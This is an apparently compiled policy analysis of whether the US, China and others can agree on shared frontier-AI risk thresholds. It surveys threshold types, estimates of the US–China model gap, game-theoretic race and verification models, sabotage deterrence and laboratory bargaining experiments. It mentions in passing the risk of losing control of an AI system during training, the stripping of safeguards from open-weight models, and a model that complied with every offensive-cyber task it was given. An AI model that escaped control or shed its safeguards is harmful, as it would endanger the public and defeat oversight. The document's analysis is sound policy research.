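# Whether rival governments can agree on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI

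## What a shared risk threshold is and what agreeing to one would mean

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to identify the thresholds at which the most advanced AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. China attended the summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not listed as a signatory.

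A threshold here is a line set in advance, so that nobody has to argue about where it lies when a model reaches it. It is shared when several governments accept it as the point where stated duties or limits begin. Diplomats call any such line a "risk threshold", but specialists use that term for only one kind.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that officials dropped the word "today's" from an earlier definition, which makes the frontier move as models improve. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, after better models have surpassed it. A lasting threshold therefore has to refer to something other than a model's rank.

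### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold applies to a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Engineers count this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations (a total, not a speed), and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. A developer can forecast the figure before training starts. But the figure doesn't measure whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and it tracks general ability less well than it used to. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained the GPT-4 of March 2023 on 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 on about a fifth as much. Yet R1 scores 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate of many tests, while that GPT-4 scores about 126. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the more capable R1. *Intolerable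 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, lists better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms among the reasons compute has become a weaker guide to ability. Like Koessler and colleagues, it treats compute only as a first filter.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers an example that fits the pathogen case in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Testers use a structured test, called an evaluation, to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. They might, for example, have untrained people plan the work with and without the model and compare the results. Most companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that link capabilities to safeguards,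 rely on capability thresholds. But how dangerous such a model is also depends heavily on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, as Koessler and colleagues note.

A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In an example from the same paper, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Aviation regulators, however, have accident data and failure modes that engineers understand. AI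 has little of either, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that for now risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds but not decide releases by themselves.

An incident threshold sets how serious an AI event must be before one government tells another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a 2026 paper, contrasts two existing definitions that governments might borrow. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If police found a half-grown pathogen culture and a long AI chat log in a rented garage before anyone had died, the case would fall below both figures. The EU's AI Act uses "serious harm to a person's health", which developers have no scale to measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that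 most reporting rules in those jurisdictions name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. All these rules cover what companies tell authorities, so a threshold for governments to notify each other would be an additional rule.

### The danger, the line and the consequence

Governments that want a shared threshold have to agree on what the danger is, where the threshold lies, and what happens when a model crosses it. The Seoul signatories agreed on a danger, recognising that a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. They did not define how much help counts as meaningful.

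That omission is hard to fix, even between governments that accept the same level of risk. Suppose two of them accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model turns a failed attack into a successful one. If N people try each year, and the model raises each one's chance of success by d, the added chance is roughly N × d. A government that believes 10 people are trying can tolerate a d of one in 100,000. One that believes 100 are trying can tolerate only one in a million. Their capability thresholds therefore differ by a factor of ten, even though their risk threshold is the same. Governments estimate N from intelligence, which rivals don't usually share. In practice, they would also accept different levels of risk, because they weigh a model's benefits, the cost of precautions and their own uncertainty differently.

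Governments that agree on a threshold still have to decide what happens when a model crosses it. The developer might have to add safeguards, notify a regulator, run further tests or wait for permission. A red line is a stricter kind of threshold that no developer may cross, whatever the safeguards. Different restrictions would hurt different companies. A ban on publishing weights would hurt Chinese developers, because several of their best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall them. A cap on training compute would do more harm to American developers, who have far more compute.

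The choice of consequence matters because models with similar abilities can behave very differently. In August 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks the testers gave it.

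### A ladder of agreement

Governments can agree on more or less of this. Five degrees are worth keeping apart, in rising order of what they demand:

1. Common statement. Governments name a danger together, as they did in Seoul. They need not agree on a line or a consequence.
2. Notice of incidents. Governments tell each other when an event passes an incident threshold, perhaps over a hotline. This is a confidence-building measure: it lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival builds.
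3. Common tests. Governments run the same evaluations, so that "can help a novice" stands for the same measured result in both capitals.
4. Matching national rules. Each government writes the same line and the same consequence into its own law and polices its own companies.
5. Binding limits with verification. A treaty fixes the limits, and each party has the means to check that the others keep to them. Inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

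Allies already run common tests in some cases. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They judged it significantly less capable than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It is much easier for two friendly governments to examine a third country's model than for either to let a rival examine models from its own country.

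The steps toward agreement need not come in order. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations ahead of the February 2025 Paris summit, wanted governments to agree that thresholds were necessary, adopt rough interim ones, settle a common vocabulary and set up national regulators by the end of that year. It followed the model of civil nuclear power, where an international agency describes what a national regulator should do and each country decides how to do it. Such a plan would give countries matching rules without sending inspectors across borders. Its weakness is that two countries can pass identical wording and apply it differently, which only common tests would reveal.

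### What the main players want and fear

The United States wants to keep its lead. The London think tank Chatham House argues that because the country hosts so many of the largest AI companies, it can regulate them at home and has no incentive to bind them by international agreement, and that Washington has preferred to shield them from regulation altogether. The fear is that a rival will be first to build AI powerful enough to confer an advantage nobody else can match. Restraint has some support among people who have run American security policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in October 2026 that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

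China wants to catch up, but it lacks chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. A deal that froze computing capacity at current levels would preserve that disadvantage, so China would naturally want access to chips in return for any limit. Beijing also wants a say in writing the rules, and Chatham House describes it as strengthening its own multilateral systems while the United States leaves existing ones. In Chatham House's reading, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, it rules out the top rung of the ladder in its most intrusive form but leaves the lower rungs open.

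Volz and Metz wrote in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) that the United States and China both see the race as militarily, technologically and economically decisive. Expectations of a serious accord were low when Xi Jinping visited Washington that September.

The EU has a detailed AI law but few frontier companies and little chip manufacturing. It worries about losing growth and provoking a backlash from Washington, and Chatham House sees it drifting from safety towards competitiveness. The British government pledged to regulate AI but has since concentrated on attracting American investment, though its testing institute gives it some technical credibility. States without frontier developers mostly want access to models, data and computing power, which they must get from the United States or China. Many of them would see a threshold that keeps the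 best models from crossing borders as a cut in supply, even though they too would suffer the consequences of a released pathogen.

### The gap between the United States and China

The usual measure of the gap between Chinese and American models is the number of days since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this for 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models of different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so the date of an estimate matters almost as much as the method.

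Most other estimates are longer. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier on CAISI's own aggregate measure (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI gives an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, in data that include models up to December 2025. In November 2026, Wang put the gap at six to nine months. Sullivan and the Western experts whom Volz and Metz consulted said about six, but these are informed judgements, not measurements. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts in July who thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

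The gap between US and Chinese models looks tiny when measured in scores instead of dates. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, because how much progress a point represents depends on the scale.

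The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months where the test data were public and by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which is a reason to treat the shortest estimates as a minimum. Nearly all the measurements from 2026 fall between three and nine months, and the true lag is probably not at the bottom of that range.

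Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, their lag behind closed models is close to the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months on average between January and May 2026. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on 16 October. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count. In the pathogen case, this lag is the warning time between the first closed model that can help a novice and a comparable open-weight model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

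A gap of this size gives the two governments reasons both to refuse a shared threshold and to accept one. If the threshold is set just above the best American model, American companies have to stop first while Chinese companies keep catching up, and the American lead is gone within three to nine months. A country two or three years ahead could pause for that long and still be ahead. If the threshold is set between the two countries' best models, the Americans have already passed it, and China has to give up capabilities its rival has unless the Americans agree to withdraw models already in use. But a short gap also means that neither country can do much alone. If the United States forbade its companies to release a model that can help with pathogens, an equally capable Chinese model could follow within the year. American restraint would then have gained little beyond some months to prepare,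 which is a strong reason to want China in the agreement.

The two sides may disagree about the size of the gap between them. An official in Beijing who believes the difference is 3 percent may regard a joint halt as preserving near-parity, while an official in Washington who believes it is eight months will see it as giving up an eight-month lead. Each month of that lead also counts for more than it used to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI improves more in each one.

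## Formal models of when rival states gain from a common limit

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out whether the United States and China have more reason to accept a shared threshold than to refuse one. It shows what the two governments would have to believe for an agreement to be worth keeping, but it can't forecast what they will do.

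### A game of one round

Suppose two states have agreed on a threshold, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold to it or exceed it. They are competing for 100 units of wealth and power. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one exceeds the threshold, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Exceeding the threshold may cause a catastrophe in which each state loses L units. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if one state exceeds the threshold and 20% if both do. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works the same way with other numbers.

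| Payoff to the state choosing the row | Rival holds | Rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 50 | 20 − 0.15L |
| Exceed | 80 − 0.15L | 50 − 0.2L |

If its rival keeps to the limit, a state that exceeds it gains 30 units and adds 0.15L to its expected loss, so exceeding is worthwhile when L is below 200. If the rival exceeds the limit, the state still gains 30 units by doing the same, but this raises the risk only from 15% to 20%. The added expected loss is then 0.05L, so exceeding is worthwhile when L is below 600.

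When L is below 200, exceeding the limit is therefore each state's dominant strategy, meaning that the state does better by exceeding it whether or not its rival does. At L = 100, both states exceed the limit and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by holding to it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty does not change it.

When L is between 200 and 600, each state's best choice depends on what its rival does. Both holding and both exceeding are stable outcomes, because neither state gains by changing course alone. This is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. An agreement is useful here even without punishment, because it gives each state a reason to expect restraint. The confidence a state needs in its rival falls as L rises. At 250 it should hold only if it thinks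 the rival is at least 70% likely to hold, while at 400 a 25% chance is enough. Above 600, holding dominates, so a state would stop at the threshold even if its rival exceeded it.

L is a belief, and the two governments may hold different ones. If one puts it at 100 and the other at 400, the sceptical government exceeds the limit, and the worried one, expecting this, exceeds it too, even though it didn't want a race.

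An L of 200 is also large, at twice the value of everything the two states are competing for. Human extinction would easily be a loss of that size, but a pathogen release that killed thousands and left both states standing might not be. States give up less by keeping a narrow limit. If the threshold only obliges companies to stop their models from helping novices make pathogens, a state that ignores it might gain 3 units instead of 30. Exceeding then dominates only when L is below 20, and holding dominates when L is above 60. Governments that can't agree to cap general ability might still agree on a narrow danger like this one.

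### Repeated rounds and the chance of detection

States deal with each other for years, so a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race. Suppose the game with L = 100 is repeated indefinitely and both states start by holding. If one cheats, the other detects it with probability d in each round and then races forever. Cheating yields 65 in the round instead of 50, a gain of 15. Once detected, the cheater loses 20 in every later round, because mutual racing yields 30 instead of the 50 from mutual holding.

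What those later rounds are worth today depends on how heavily the state weights the future. If it values each round at w times the one before it, all the later rounds together count for w/(1 − w) rounds now. Compliance is therefore worthwhile when

15 ≤ d × 20 × w/(1 − w).

At w = 0.9, the future counts for nine rounds, a detected cheater loses 180, and d needs to be only about 0.08. At w = 0.5, the future counts for one round, the loss falls to 20, and d has to reach 0.75. Below about w = 0.43, even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating. When the inequality holds, the agreement is self-enforcing because each party does better by keeping it than by leaving or cheating.

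The belief that a decisive lead is near makes agreement harder because it lowers w. The threat of punishment deters a state only if it expects its rival to still be able to punish it later. If a state with w = 0.9 comes to believe that each round carries a 44% chance of one side winning permanently, its effective weight falls to 0.5, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 8% to 75%. The same belief also raises the prize. If a lone racer got 95 units instead of 80, the boundaries in the one-round game would rise from 200 and 600 to 300 and 900.

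*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models the race as a repeated game between two countries. In each round, each country invests at a normal or an accelerated pace. The game ends when one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military thinking. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, ordinary returns from steady development matter more than the payoff from building AGI, and the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries cautious. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, the threat deters them less because the race would probably last only a few rounds.

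Permanent punishment is also vulnerable to false alarms, which the inequality leaves out. If monitoring wrongly reported a violation in 5% of rounds, an agreement between two states that never cheated would last 20 rounds on average.

### Why detection is hard to buy

A state could raise d by letting its rival monitor it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states seldom do this. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. The watcher can attack, start an arms race or offer a settlement. Under a deal, the other state stays unarmed in return for better terms. The watcher monitors the other state through either its own intelligence or cooperation, such as inspections.

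Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the other state was arming, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. The obstacle is the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, yet reveal so little that the inspecting state still prefers the deal to exploiting what it has learned. No deal exists if the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum that is safe.

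Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. These are major cases, since their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and they have to infer from documents what leaders feared.

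The trade-off gets worse as w falls. Suppose a state will accept inspections that catch at most half of all violations. At w = 0.9, any detection rate between 8% and 50% supports a deal. At w = 0.5, the rival needs a rate of 75%, so no deal is possible. States that expect a decisive lead soon therefore demand the most inspection, and they probably also have the secrets they least want to reveal.

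The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are widely used, and their military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. States reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in this "dead zone". The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves and set aside differences in power and domestic politics.

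Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too, in their chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because verifying limits on foundation models would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for their use. Instead, they suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware.

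Coe and Vaynman's argument is strong against a treaty on military AI but weaker against some shared thresholds. A rule against models that help novices make pathogens applies to every model, so inspectors don't have to distinguish military models from civilian ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a rival government can test it without anyone's permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, rivals could then rely on their own intelligence instead of inspections. Models whose weights companies keep private remain a problem, and these usually include the strongest ones.

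Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production happens slowly in a few large plants, while weapons work could happen quickly at many military bases. By the same logic, a compute threshold that applies to large data centres should need less intrusive inspection than a capability threshold for unreleased models, and hardware that reported training runs without exposing the weights would ease the trade-off further. But compute is a worse measure of danger than capability, as the comparison of GPT-4 with R1 showed.

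### Choosing the terms and the members

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, each holding out for the terms it prefers, and then face the temptation to cheat. When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, but states also hold out longer for better terms because they will have to live with the result for a long time.

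This effect can be large in the worked game. Suppose there are two possible limits, one that gives the United States 55 units per round and China 45, and another that gives them the reverse. Until they agree, they race and get 30 each. A state with w = 0.5 would rather concede at once than race for even one round to get the limit it prefers, while a state with w = 0.9 would race for up to four rounds. The same patience that cut the necessary detection rate to 8% therefore also delays agreement. A ban on publishing weights and a cap on training compute are roughly such a pair, with the ban better for the United States and the cap better for China. Talks between two patient governments could therefore take a long time even if both would honour the result.

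Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models how many countries will join a treaty when no court can make them stay. Barrett looked for agreements that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. When a member leaves, the others cut their own efforts somewhat because they have one fewer beneficiary to consider. That is the only penalty the leaver faces, and it is often smaller than what the leaver saves. In a simple version of the model, each unit of effort benefits all countries equally and costs its provider more than the last. No more than three countries then stay in, however many there are. Barrett found that large agreements hold together mainly where full cooperation would gain little over what countries do separately.

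Two countries lead in frontier AI, so a limit on the most advanced models could start with a group small enough to be stable in Barrett's model. Other countries could still benefit from the lower risk while hosting developers who wanted to avoid the limit. This problem is worse for pathogens than for pollution, because a single open-weight model from a country outside the agreement could undo much of what the members had achieved.

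### Models of the AI race

Formal work on AI itself begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the teams' hostility to each other and usually with their number. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to give up safety. In the repeated game, information about whether a rival is keeping a promise has the opposite effect.

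Armstrong and his co-authors gave the teams no option to stop, and they counted disaster as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Later models relax both assumptions. In the one-round version of the RAND model, the first country to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.25, this gain is 15. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 15 and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is above 15.

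Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premises and conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a rival has a strong reason to start a war to prevent it, and a hurried developer may lose control of it. In their argument, the assumptions that make the prize large also make the race more dangerous, so L rises with the prize. This is an important reply to the argument about decisive leads, but it doesn't show that L rises faster than the prize.

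Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how large the loss would have to be. Two states choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first but, if it wins, carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

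- Below C = 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are stable.
- Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less likely to decide the outcome. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, the lower boundary rises to about 2.9.

The model gives different results when one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, since the laggard has little to lose. On this account, China would be harder to persuade than the United States. But this result assumes that the leader keeps its full advantage while both states pause. A threshold just above the best American model would instead let Chinese companies catch up, which gives the leader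 much more reason to refuse. Two of the authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to check the choice of assumptions, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continuously choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only when the better model exceeds that level. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as that level rises.

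When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk pacing is stable while unconditional racing is not. The boundaries between these ranges are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the top development speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the top development speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth by waiting for safety to advance.

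Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide its newest model for a fixed time before deploying it. At intermediate risk, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, because a long one lets a company that cheats build a large lead before its rival can respond. A shared threshold would therefore require governments to see models while they are still inside the companies, where the trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model is about profit, and a government may accept risks to its economy for the sake of security.

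*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, also finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Several of these papers agree that enough shared danger turns a race into a problem of trust. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result follows from their shared assumption that a catastrophe hurts both sides and racing makes one more likely.

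### The case that states will race

The opposing view, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out before criticising it, rests on different payoffs. A state gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if nobody does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it does better by racing whatever its rival does. These payoffs assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay spread widely in 2024, as calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

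Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. They also point out that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, so the assumption that others will race is partly self-fulfilling. This second objection works best before the rival has committed to racing, so it is less persuasive to a government that already sees the other side building as fast as it can.

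Dasdan (2026) generalises the pessimistic case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. If each actor always does better by defecting, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated, universal defection is the only stable outcome of a single round. Proof-checking software has confirmed the mathematics, but the theorem applies to AI only if each actor does always do better by defecting, which is disputed. Dasdan also uses personal judgement to score several problems on a "Tragedy Index", where the governance of transformative AI comes out worse than climate change or nuclear weapons.

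### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that trusts neither racing nor a treaty might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that saw a rival nearing AI dominance would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. Knowing this, each side would refrain from seeking dominance.

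In the repeated game, sabotage increases the punishment. If detection also brings an attack on the impatient state (w = 0.5) that lowers its payoff by 40 units in the next round, the total penalty doubles from 20 to 40, and the necessary detection rate falls from 75% to about 38%. The watching state relies on its own spies, so no state has to admit inspectors, which makes sabotage attractive where the transparency-security trade-off rules out a treaty.

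The threat has to be believable, however. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival thinks it can do enough damage. American AI infrastructure is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so leaving it deliberately exposed would be physically and politically hard. A state also can't both protect its data centres as well as possible and keep them open to attack. Covert attacks are difficult to attribute, which weakens the threat of retaliation, and small ones can escalate into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, so by their account the proposed remedy could cause one of the harms it is meant to prevent.

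Governments that rely on sabotage still need a threshold, because each has to know roughly what the other would treat as a bid for dominance. Otherwise, Beijing might attack a training run that Washington considers routine. False alarms also do far more harm under sabotage than under a treaty, which lets a government ask for an explanation before it retaliates.

### What the disagreement turns on

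Most of the disagreement comes from different views of how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning, which none of the models estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of the danger has been rising, citing expert letters, polls and the new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. The trend is less clear than they suggest, because Britain and the EU have since shifted towards competitiveness. A government's public statements about AI risk are also weak evidence of what it would give up to reduce that risk.

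Whether restraint by one state alone can make sense depends on how much a model assumes it lowers the risk. In the RAND model, one accelerating country creates the full risk, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does the same. In the worked game, the second racer adds five percentage points of risk, enough for a sufficiently frightened state to hold back alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses and still wins avoids catastrophe altogether, so restraint by one side is worth much more. Which assumption is most realistic depends on the danger. A second careless release adds little risk if the first would already put pathogen instructions in everyone's hands, but two reckless projects may be nearly twice as dangerous as one if the danger is losing control of a system during training.

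Where both racing and restraint are stable, the models don't predict which one governments will end up with. That depends on expectations, which researchers can at least observe in laboratory experiments where people play for money. Nearly all the models also treat a state as one calculating person, although an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about that than about rounds far in the future. Such turnover could lower w and hurt cooperation, but it might also help. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

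## Laboratory experiments on bargaining around a danger threshold

Researchers usually study how groups avoid a shared disaster by having people play a threshold public-goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund reaches a target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone risks a heavy loss, including those who paid. Most of these games are about climate change, but any group that has to share the burden of avoiding a disaster faces the same problem.

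Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a version of this experiment in 2008 that later researchers have often copied. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players each got €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target was €120, an average of €20 each. If a group missed it, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the experimental condition. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk of loss was 90%.

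At a 10% risk of loss, failure made sense, because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, against €20 for one who paid a fair share. At 50%, the two choices were worth the same. At 90%, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4, so groups that failed acted against their own interest. The players could not talk to each other.

### When nobody knows where the target lies

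*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that put 400 students into groups of ten and varied what they knew. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

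In one version the players knew both the target and the damage. In the others the damage could be anything from €10 to €20, the target could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A computerised wheel picked the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

When groups knew both the target and the damage, eight of ten avoided disaster. All ten did when only the damage was uncertain. None did when the target was uncertain, whether or not they knew the damage. Groups bought about 151 chips on average when they knew both, 156 when only the damage was uncertain, and 77 when only the target was uncertain.

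This happens because one player's chips can decide whether the group reaches the target. Suppose the target is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75, a net cost of €5.25. Without them, that player loses €15, so buying them is in the player's own interest as long as the others buy theirs, which makes the game a stag hunt. Uncertainty about the size of the damage changes little, because the chips still prevent an average loss of €15.

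When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, only 200 are sure to be enough, so each of the ten players has to buy 20. If the other nine do, each chip the tenth player buys lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to that player, and pays back another €0.05. Each player's last ten chips cost €1 each, so a selfish player doesn't buy them. If everyone reasons this way, the group buys only the 100 cheap chips. But 100 chips don't reduce the risk at all, so a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05, and a selfish player stops buying those too. Uncertainty about the target has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Real players were more generous than this, with 30% buying nothing and 36% buying exactly ten chips.

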